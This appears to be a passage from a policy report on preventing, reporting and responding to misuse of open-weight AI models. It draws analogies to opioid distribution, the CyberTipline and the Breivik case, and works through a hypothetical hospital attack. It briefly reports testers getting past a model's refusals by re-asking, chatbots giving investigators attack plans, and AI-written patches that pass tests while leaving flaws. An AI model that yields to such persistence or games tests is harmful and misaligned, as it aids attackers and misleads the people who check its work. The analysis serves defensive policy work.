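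The scans found servers that could be misused, but they could not show who was using them or what they were asking for, and they missed every machine behind a firewall. In January 2026, the security company Pillar Security provided evidence that criminals exploit such servers when it described a group that searched for open AI servers and resold access to them. Customers of such a service can avoid inference providers' checks, while the machine's owner pays for the electricity and may become the first suspect.

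Finding the owner is often difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method. About 32 percent (some 56,000 hosts) were with the largest cloud companies, which know their customers and can shut down a machine. A similar share were on home and telecom networks, where a security team has no contract with the owner and cannot intervene. Internet providers could forward a warning to the customer, as some do for computers infected with viruses. Since most owners probably made a mistake, a warning is more appropriate than a penalty. Censys could then repeat the scan to see how many machines no longer appeared.

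### Pill presses and the eBay settlement

Drug laws regulate equipment as well as ingredients. Under Article 13 of the 1988 UN convention, governments should prevent the diversion of equipment to illegal drug production. In the United States, companies that sell pill presses must identify their buyers, keep records and report sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Makers of vitamins and medicines use these machines, but traffickers also use them to turn fentanyl into fake prescription tablets.

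In January 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle US government allegations that it had not met the requirements for identity checks, records and reports when thousands of pill presses and capsule-filling machines were sold through its site. The government also alleged that hundreds of the buyers had bought moulds or stamps for making counterfeit pills. eBay denied the allegations, and because the case was settled, no court decided whether an online marketplace has the same duties as a seller.

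The buyers' other purchases were the most revealing evidence in the case. Someone who buys a small press may make herbal supplements, but there are few innocent reasons to also order a stamp with a drug company's logo. eBay had records of both orders. Cloud companies rarely have evidence that strong. The nearest equivalent would be a customer asking a company to run a model advertised for fraud, which the company can notice only if it knows which model the customer has chosen.

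A press also lasts for years, so the seller has only one chance to check the buyer. The same is true of a shop that sells a powerful computer. A company that rents out computing time can check the customer again at each payment, but this helps only if the later payments give it new information.

### Where US customer checks stand

The United States has considered making cloud companies identify their foreign customers, as banks do. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule under two presidential orders, the first of which told it to set minimum standards for verifying foreign account holders' identities. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would also have to keep records, according to the law firm Baker Botts. They would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

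AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, but the identity requirement came from the other. Even if the department finished the rule, it would not cover American customers. It also might not apply to a company that sells only a model's answers, because it was written for services on which customers run software of their own choice.

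The Commerce Department did bring in a different rule on 19 November 2026, which restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

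This rule will produce better customer records, but it is aimed at companies training advanced models, and a person misusing a finished model will rarely come near its threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 of them. A server with eight H200s can run Inkling and reaches about 1 percent of the threshold. The rule also focuses on where a customer's company is based, which doesn't show whether the customer is committing fraud.

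When the government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Smaller hosts would find it even harder to comply with such an order. They may also face new duties based on where a model comes from, since the Trump administration was reportedly considering making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

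### How much lawful users should have to reveal

Privacy is part of the appeal of open models, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports growing demand from companies that want to run them on infrastructure they control. If cloud companies inspected rented machines for misuse, they would expose all their customers' data to find a few criminals. Those criminals could then move to a private server.

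Inference providers have a better case for automated checks, because their software already has to process every request. The checks should look for a short list of serious harms. Most warnings may be false alarms, so a person should review a warning before the provider closes an account. Security researchers are especially likely to cause false alarms, so a provider could let them explain their work in advance.

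When customers rent whole machines, cloud companies could verify their identities and inspect the machines' contents only under a court order. Choosing which rentals to check is difficult because powerful machines are cheap by the hour. Hugging Face offers an eight-chip setup for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, so four hours cost $88. A spending threshold low enough to cover that rental would also apply to students and small companies. Checking the identity of everyone who rents a machine of this size would be simpler, but it would reduce privacy and access in the same way as identity checks on downloads.

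Strict checks at well-known companies may also drive lawful and unlawful customers to hosts that don't vet them. An auditor could measure this by opening accounts under invented business names at a range of providers and sending harmless test requests that any working filter should flag. The results would show which providers notice the requests, how long they take to act, and how many mistakenly close a genuine security researcher's account.

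## Reporting suspicious activity and incidents

An inference provider that closes a suspicious account protects its own service, but the customer can sign up with a competitor the same day. Police and other companies can act only if the provider reports what it saw. Governments have long required such reports from companies that sell medicines and chemicals, with mixed results. In the United States, distributors shipped vast quantities of opioid painkillers without reporting suspicious orders, and the regulator made little use of the reports it did receive. In Norway, customs officers gave a man's name to the security police, but he was not stopped and later killed 77 people.

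### How opioids reached small towns in West Virginia

Distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. US regulations require distributors to run a system for spotting suspicious orders of controlled drugs, including orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, handled about 85 percent of the drug supply.

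The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) examined shipments to West Virginia by these three distributors and two smaller ones. Between 2007 and 2012, distributors shipped more than 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to the state. Over six years, 1,728 West Virginians died of overdoses of those two painkillers, according to a report quoted in DeGette's *Opening Statement* (2018) at a committee hearing. Pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people, received 20.8 million opioid pills in ten years, or nearly 700 per resident per year. One pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, received almost nine million in two years.

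Distributors set monthly limits on what some pharmacies could buy, and orders above the limit were supposed to prompt questions. But distributors could also raise the limits. In June 2008, Cardinal Health raised the hydrocodone limit for one Williamson pharmacy five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses a month, which was fifteen times the original limit. The company's files contain no reason for any of the increases. The pharmacy didn't reach the new limit in the nearly three years it applied, so the limit never flagged an order.

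McKesson had a limit for the Kermit pharmacy but didn't enforce it. In 2007 it shipped the pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the limit set by its own monitoring programme. Its file on the pharmacy held a single document, in which the owner declared that the business filled only legitimate prescriptions.

A drug distributor that refuses an order loses the sale and may lose the customer to a less careful competitor. In 2015, H.D. Smith resumed supplying a pharmacy that two other distributors had recently dropped. The pharmacy itself disclosed that one of them had dropped it because of how much hydrocodone it ordered.

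### How Masters and McKesson ignored their own systems

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, had a sensible procedure on paper, which it set up after paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle DEA charges over sales to internet pharmacies. As Judge Pillard (2017) describes in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, a computer program held any order that took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months or had unusual timing. Staff then had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently and compare the order with the pharmacy's dispensing records.

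On hundreds of occasions, staff neither reported a held order nor completed these checks. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program no longer flagged them. They also accepted pharmacies' explanations without checking them, and did not report orders even when the pharmacy's answer confirmed the suspicion. The DEA revoked the company's registration to sell controlled drugs, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

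The court ruled that a held order was suspicious even before staff investigated it, and that Masters had to report it unless staff dispelled the suspicion. Masters had argued that a held order became suspicious only after the investigation. The court's rule stops a company from avoiding reports by leaving its investigations unfinished.

The size test was poor, though. If a pharmacy's orders vary at random from month to month, the latest month has a one in seven chance of being the highest of seven, so the program would often hold orders from ordinary pharmacies. A pharmacy that had always ordered far too much could keep ordering the same amount without exceeding its limit. Comparing pharmacies with each other works better. The Kermit pharmacy received about 13 million doses between 2006 and 2012, while four chain pharmacies in the same area each received at most 2.66 million between 2006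 and 2016.

The drug distributor McKesson paid a record $150 million in 2017 to settle government allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. In Colorado, it processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013 but reported only 16 as suspicious, all connected to one customer it had recently dropped, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million over similar allegations in 2008. The 2017 settlement also required it to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states and accept an independent monitor.

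McKesson reported no suspicious orders in West Virginia until August 2013, the same year the DEA served it with an inspection warrant in Colorado. By the end of 2017, it had reported more than 10,000, or about 190 a month. Enforcement probably caused much of that increase, but a company that fears a fine may also report orders it doesn't suspect.

Courts are still deciding how much responsibility the distributors bear. In October 2025, an appeals court revived a $2.5 billion lawsuit by a West Virginia city and county against the three largest distributors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025). The appeals court told the lower court to consider how the distributors' pattern of raising limits affected their duty to report, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025).

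### What the regulator did with its data

DEA could add up what each pharmacy bought from all its suppliers, which no single distributor could do, because manufacturers and distributors sent it records of about 90 million transactions a year. Before 2010, however, it used these records mainly to strengthen cases against suspects it had already found. Its acting head agreed at a 2018 hearing that anyone looking at the raw figures would have noticed the Kermit pharmacy. DEA had only two investigators working on diversion in West Virginia in 2006.

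The DEA made even less use of the suspicious-order reports. It set up a national database for them in 2008. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others sent their reports to local offices, whose staff couldn't find them when the inspectors asked. The rules also didn't require companies to explain why they considered an order suspicious.

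Even a detailed warning could have little effect on the pharmacy it named. In 2008, H.D. Smith reported 67 orders from Tug Valley Pharmacy to DEA in two months and said that two doctors had written about 87 percent of the pharmacy's hydrocodone prescriptions. Both doctors eventually lost or gave up their DEA registrations, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee found no sign that DEA had taken action against the pharmacy.

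Distributors complained that they heard little back from DEA. DEA said it couldn't name suspect pharmacies to them because a pharmacy would have no chance to answer the accusation. That concern is fair, but withholding the names left each distributor knowing only about its own sales. A 2018 law found a reasonable compromise by requiring DEA to tell distributors how many suppliers a pharmacy has and how many opioids it receives in total. Distributors get the facts they need without DEA officially accusing their customers. The same law ordered DEA to build a central database of suspicious orders.

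DEA has since improved its tools, introducing a new analysis platform in 2021 after GAO recommended in January 2020 that it use algorithms to look for unusual patterns. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. GAO had earlier objected to DEA's proposal to measure progress by the leads it produced, because that wouldn't show whether the leads reduced diversion.

### The warning about Anders Breivik

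On 22 July 2011, the Norwegian far-right extremist Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 more in an attack on a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Months earlier, Norwegian customs, which was taking part in an international project called Global Shield to track chemicals used in homemade bombs, had given his name to the security police. Breivik had made a purchase of about 120 kroner (roughly $20) from an online shop in Poland, and his name was on a list of several dozen buyers.

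The security police didn't follow up on the tip before the attacks. The July 22 Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in 2012 that the security police could have become aware of Breivik beforehand with better working methods and a broader focus, but it found no grounds to say they could and should have prevented the attacks.

This is a fair judgement, because a $20 purchase is weak evidence. It would have been more worrying alongside other records. Breivik legally bought a semi-automatic rifle in 2010, and in May 2011 he bought about six tonnes of fertiliser through a farm business he had registered. Each transaction had an innocent explanation, and a different organisation held each record.

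The causes differed from those in West Virginia. Customs had no sale to lose, and it did pass on the information. The list was also short enough to check. At an hour per name, one officer could have made basic enquiries about 60 people in less than two weeks. Someone should have had a duty to check the tip by a set date and to look again if new information arrived. Sellers in the EU now have 24 hours to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, but reporting quickly doesn't help if nobody checks the report for months.

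### Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

AI providers have a harder problem than the Norwegian police, because they have far more people to check. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are planning serious harm. Its software correctly flags 99 percent of malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will produce

- about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10)
- about 10,000 false ones (0.01 × 999,990)

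Only about one alert in a thousand is correct, even though the software sounds 99 percent accurate. More generally, if b is the share of users who are malicious, s the share of them that the test catches, and f the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b))

When malicious users are this rare, reducing f helps much more than raising s. A provider may therefore do better with a test that misses more of them:

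| Malicious users caught | Innocent users flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Reviewing the alerts in the top row at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A provider that forwarded them without review would leave that work to the police and give them the names of 10,000 innocent people. The alerts in the bottom row are much easier to manage, but they miss five of the ten malicious users. That may be acceptable for fraud but not for attempts to make a biological weapon.

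A second test can remove many false alarms. If it had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, about 100 false alerts and nearly all the true ones would remain. In practice the mistakes would overlap. Both tests will flag a security researcher who asks for working malware and a novelist writing about a poisoner. The second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as payment with a stolen card or an attempt to find a victim's address.

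Providers can also focus on models where misuse is more common. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 customers using a model advertised for crime are malicious. The original test would produce 99 true alerts and 99 false ones. The public signals described earlier, such as a model's description or its declared parent, are best used to decide where to look more closely, because they can't identify a criminal.

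### What AI developers have to report

New AI laws mostly require reports about incidents, meaning harm that has already happened or a serious loss of control over a model. Three sets of rules have deadlines:

| Rules | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
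| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |

Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code binds those that do. Tse and colleagues note that the code's requirement to track and report serious incidents also covers openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

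Much of the misuse of open models falls outside these rules. In California, for example, reportable incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Defrauding a pensioner of her savings or making a sexual deepfake doesn't qualify. Another category covers injuries that follow from the theft of a model's weights, which has little relevance to open models because anyone can download their weights.

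California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inkling is very unlikely to be covered. It uses 41 billion weights for each token, so by the formula given earlier, it would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold.

None of the three sets of rules requires a provider to report a customer who merely looks suspicious. They therefore have no equivalent of a distributor's suspicious-order report, which is meant to reach the authorities before anyone gets hurt.

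### What an open-weight developer could know in time

The deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident or of its model's involvement. A developer that has published its weights may learn months later or never, and it can avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents. The EU code partly addresses this. Under the code, companies should search for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and downstream companies to report problems. A public reporting address that records when each message arrives would make it harder for a developer to claim that it didn't know.

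Alibaba developed the model used in the LAMEHUG attack described earlier, but it could have learned about the attack only from others, such as Hugging Face or the Ukrainian emergency team that published a warning. If the attackers had run the model on their own machine, the Ukrainian team would have been the only likely source.

Once someone had told it, an open-weight developer could supply some useful facts within 72 hours:

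- which version of the model the evidence points to, and how certain that is
- whether the model can do what the attacker apparently used it for, based on tests before release
- which popular derivatives have the same ability, and which companies are known to host them
- whether the published safeguards should have refused the request

A developer couldn't tell who sent the requests to a released model or how many other victims there were. Tracing an output may take weeks, and a short message may never yield a reliable match. The developer should therefore send a brief report on time and correct it later. The EU code allows for this, since it calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

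Developers may hesitate to report when their evidence is weak because the report could look like an admission of fault. Authorities could encourage early reports by treating them as information about an incident and deciding blame separately.

### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline is the national hotline to which US platforms must report child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs it. NCMEC staff try to work out where the offence took place and pass the report to the right police force in the United States or abroad.

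The CyberTipline avoids several of the faults in DEA's system. Every platform uses the same channel, so reports don't get lost in local offices, and NCMEC can connect reports about the same person from different companies. Many reports also begin when an uploaded file matches one on a list of known abuse images, and these matches are rarely wrong. An AI provider usually has no such list for requests, because users can phrase the same harmful question in many ways.

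Software that searches for new abuse images is less reliable than software that matches known ones. In 2022, The New York Times described a father whom Google had reported after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Police found that he had committed no crime, but Google didn't restore his account. Any AI provider that reports its users needs an appeal process that can correct the report and reverse the company's own penalties.

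The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, when it began letting platforms combine reports about the same event. AI is adding to the work. Mai and colleagues cite an Internet Watch Foundation count in which AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased more than 260-fold between 2024 and 2025.

Many reports lack the details that police need. US law leaves most of the contents of a report to the platform's discretion and doesn't require platforms to search for abuse. In 2023, about 4 percent of reports from companies, or more than a million, had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to decide which reports to investigate first, partly because platforms left important fields blank.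 Some platforms didn't state whether an employee had looked at the file, which can determine whether police need a warrant to open it.

NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in January 2026. Amazon had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected for training AI models, and had removed them from its training data. But it didn't provide details of where the images came from. NCMEC said it could not act on the reports, and police couldn't use them to find the people who had published the images.

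Congress improved one part of the system in 2024 by requiring platforms to keep the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days. Investigators who reach a report after six months can still ask for the evidence. A reporting duty for AI services would need a similar requirement to preserve flagged material, even for customers with zero data retention.

### What a report should contain

A useful report should let a stranger decide what to do without first writing back to the company. For suspected misuse of an open model, that requires at least the following:

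| Information | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| What happened, when, and who may be in danger | To decide how urgent the case is |
| What the company saw directly and what it inferred | To avoid treating a guess as a fact |
| Why the company flagged the activity, and how often that test is wrong | To judge the evidence; DEA's rules required no reason |
| Whether a person reviewed the alert | To separate checked cases from raw software output |
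| The model's name, version and file hash, and any known parent model | To recognize other copies and alert the companies that host them |
| Account, payment and connection details, where the law allows | To find the user and link reports from different companies |
| What the company has already done | To know whether the activity is continuing |
| What evidence the company has kept, and until when | To request it before the company deletes it |
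| A named contact | To get answers quickly |

A hosting platform that reports an add-on file made for abuse can enter the uploader and the file hash on the report form, but it may know nothing about the people who downloaded the file. It should then leave the fields about downloaders blank and state that it doesn't have the information. Requiring an answer in every field would encourage companies to guess.

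The ruling against Masters suggests that, for the most serious categories, the company should have to report a flagged case unless a reviewer records why it is harmless. With a test like the one in the top row of the false-alarm table, however, any backlog of reviews would send thousands of innocent people's details to the authorities. Regulators should apply this rule only to narrow tests with a measured error rate, and only where the possible harm is grave.

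### Who should receive it

Where to report misuse depends on the harm. Threats to someone's life should go to the police immediately, and in the United States, reports of child sexual abuse material should go to the CyberTipline. Malware is best reported to a national computer emergency response team, which can warn other targets. For other serious misuse, such as a fraud that uses several AI services, companies often have no obvious place to send a report.

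A central clearing house could fill this gap. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early-warning and incident-response mechanisms, but don't explain how they would work. Suppose a customer splits a harmful project across four inference providers, and each sees only one mildly odd request. A clearing house could link the requests by comparing coded versions of a payment card or email address. It could then tell each provider that three others had reported the same customer, much as the DEA now tells distributors how many suppliers a pharmacy has. Each provider would still have to review its own evidence before closing the account.

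The model's developer should get a different version of the report, with the technical details but no customer names. It needs to know that people have found a new way to misuse the model so that it can test its next release and warn hosts, but it doesn't need to know who they are. Other hosts should receive the same technical details.

A clearing house would also collect sensitive accusations, many of them wrong. It should delete unsupported reports after a fixed period, restrict who can search them, and let people challenge a report that led to them losing an account. If it accepted reports about any behaviour that a company disliked, it would soon receive as many reports as the CyberTipline and hold a record of millions of people's private conversations. Accepting only reports about a short list of serious harms would better protect privacy and make the clearing house easier to staff.

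The organisation that receives the reports needs deadlines too. It could promise to acknowledge each report within a day, assign it to a named person and tell the sender when the case closes. Auditors could test this by submitting realistic reports about invented customers and measuring how long each takes to reach someone who can act. Each report would carry a hidden code so that nobody opens a real investigation. The tests should include nights and holidays, and some should split one case between reports from two companies to see whether anyone connects them.

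## Responding to misuse when weights cannot be recalled

Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but responders can still close the attacker's accounts and make the model harder to find. They can also protect the people and systems under attack, which helps even when the attacker has a private copy.

### What withdrawing a model achieves

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled about 31 million bottles and later brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging. The recall was practical because the number of bottles was limited and customers were glad to return them. The new packaging didn't prevent another fatal poisoning in 1986, after which the company stopped selling over-the-counter medicines in capsules.

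A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a medicine. OpenAI finished releasing its flawed GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. The rollback took about a day and required no action from users. A company can also retire a hosted model for good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that a "rogue model" had been permanently deactivated, according to notes reproduced by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

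With gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI could only publish a corrected version. Tse and colleagues note that such a fix works only if downstream developers adopt it. A hospital probably would adopt it, but a criminal who finds the fault useful would keep the old version.

Others can redistribute an open model after its publisher takes it down, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public dataset from which the model's training data was drawn. It recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the model without added safeguards. Runway, which had published the model on Hugging Face, deleted the page in late August 2024 without announcing a reason. Another account then offered the same weights on the same platform.

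Runway's deletion mainly inconvenienced lawful users whose software fetched the model from the original address. It did not affect people who had already saved the file. In the talk mentioned earlier, Casper said that offenders who make child abuse images favour open models because they can run them offline.

### Seven steps after a report

A practical response to the misuse of an open model would have seven steps:

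1. Confirm the model and the harm. The victim's security staff or the police establish what happened, and the developer compares any recovered file or output with its own models.
2. Preserve evidence. Inference providers save account details and requests, and hosting platforms save the model's page and upload records.
3. Remove hosted copies. Platforms take down the harmful version and search for compressed or renamed copies.
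4. Cut off accounts. Inference providers close the attacker's accounts and look for others opened with the same payment details.
5. Warn those at risk. Authorities tell likely targets what to look for and how to protect themselves.
6. Repair what is being attacked. Programmers fix the software flaw, banks block the fraudulent payments, or websites take down the abusive images.
7. Reconsider the next release. The developer decides whether its next model needs more testing, stronger safeguards or a longer hosted stage.

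Responders have to collect evidence before they remove anything, so that the records survive. But they shouldn't wait until they have collected it to send warnings. A hospital needs to know which of its programs is under attack, and it can act on that without knowing which model wrote the attack.

Platforms should be more reluctant to remove a general model such as gpt-oss than a derivative made for crime, because removing the general model would cut off many more people who use it lawfully, while attackers would keep their copies.

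### A hypothetical attack on hospitals

The following incident and its numbers are hypothetical. A criminal group uses a modified open model to attack a file-transfer program that 400 hospitals use.

| Day | Who acts | What they can see | Where the response stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital finds its records encrypted and calls the national computer emergency team | The damaged server and a script containing a key for an inference provider | Nobody knows which model wrote the script |
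| 1 | The provider saves its records and closes the account | A stolen payment card, 40 flagged requests and the name of the modified model | The provider has already deleted the requests that its filter didn't flag |
| 2 | The emergency team tells the other hospitals to disconnect the program from the internet | Which hospitals have the program exposed, from an internet scan | Some hospitals need the program to send test results |
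| 3 | The developer confirms the parent model, and the hosting platform removes the modified version and 14 compressed copies | The uploader's account and a count of 9,000 downloads | Neither can tell who downloaded the model |
| 6 | The group attacks two more hospitals with a copy on its own machine | The victims see their own server logs | The provider, platform and developer see nothing |
| 10 | The two volunteers who maintain the program publish a repair | The flaw and the recovered script | The repair blocks only one of two ways in, and a complete one takes until day 17 |
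| 30 | The emergency team scans the hospitals again | 70 hospitals still run the faulty version | Small hospitals lack staff to install the repair, and police are waiting for records from another country |

Closing the account interrupted the group for five days at most. The warning on day 2 did more, because a disconnected program is safe from this attack whichever model the attackers use. Removing the modified model came too late to affect this group, though it might stop someone who reads about the attack from copying it.

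After day 3, the developer does little except test whether its other models have the same ability and tell inference providers what to look for. By day 10, progress depends mostly on two volunteers and on hospital staff who may never have heard of the model.

Some of these delays are avoidable. Tse and colleagues cite proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans. A useful plan would list current contacts at the main platforms and inference providers, and assign someone to help an overloaded maintainer test a repair. The emergency team could also keep an up-to-date list of which hospitals use which programs.

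### Early warning from closed models

Defenders would have more time if they began repairs before open models could carry out a given attack. They can get early warning from closed models, because these usually gain an ability before open models do, and the companies that host them can see some of the people trying to misuse it.

Tests on closed models can also warn of what open models may soon do. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including attacks on the electrical grid. The four companies can strengthen their safeguards, but grid operators should assume that an open model without safeguards will soon give similar help, if one doesn't already. The result doesn't establish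 how much the chatbots add to what a terrorist could find elsewhere. Such warnings can also come late. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

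The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the scores don't show how well either model would do against a well-protected company.

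Two closed models that appeared in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models kept trailing closed ones by as much as before, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warned that its results can't be used to predict whether this will happen. GLM-5.3, released in August, still trailed the leading closed models at turning flaws into working attacks.

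An attacker may also find an open model cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. Safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers, who got past refusals from another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again a few times.

### Whether defenders can repair enough in time

Anthropic is running a large test of how quickly defenders can use such a head start. In April 2026, it began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them.

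The security company VulnCheck has criticized the results. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Most of the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the count of flaws awaiting repair comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

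| Status | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Only 217 of the 5,083 flaws in the second and third rows, about 4 percent, were marked fixed in November. Many of the reports were new, so it is slightly fairer to maintainers to count only the 2,298 flaws they had received by early September. About two months later, at most 217 of those, or 9 percent, were marked fixed. Some of the others may have been duplicates or mistakes, but even if all the duplicates and withdrawals added since September came from this group, fewer than half of the remaining flaws had been fixed.

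KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that some of it rested on a misreading. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Most of the flaws may also never cause harm. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That proportion could rise as open models get better at exploiting flaws.

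Checking reports is one reason for the backlog. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then have to check the reports they receive. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

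AI can both find software flaws and write repairs for them, but the repairs need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known attack without breaking something else. Some of their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. These flaws were unusually hard to repair, so the models may do better on simple ones, and newer models may do better on both.

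Four to seven months is probably enough for a well-staffed company to repair the worst flaws it knows about. The ledger suggests that this is too short for much of the open-source software that volunteers maintain, and users still have to install each repair. Companies that use AI to find flaws could help by reporting the most dangerous ones first, with a tested repair attached, and by paying maintainers for the extra work.

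### Planning for a major attack

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a disaster and work out what could have led to it. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine predictions that a real attack could prove wrong. The researchers count an attack as major if it passes the casualty or damage thresholds in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

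Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the researcher Stephen Casper expects the first such attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. This prediction rules out little except a closed model with good safeguards, but it is useful for planning because the two cases call for different responses. A government can ask one company to switch off a closed model, but with an open-weight model, officials will need to reach many platforms and inference providers, some of them abroad, while also protecting likely targets.

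Casper told Pazzanese that the exercise was also meant to help prevent a second or third attack if a first one happens. Distributors matter most at that stage, because other people would learn from news of the attack which model to look for. A platform could decide in advance who may order an emergency removal, what evidence staff must save first, and how they will search for copies. Governments could rehearse the response with platforms and inference providers, including a case where the attackers already have the weights.

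### Changing the next release

A developer can apply what it learns from misuse to its next model. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant safety tests whenever they make a material change to a model's training data, tools or method of release. A confirmed case of misuse should prompt new tests too, because it may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed.

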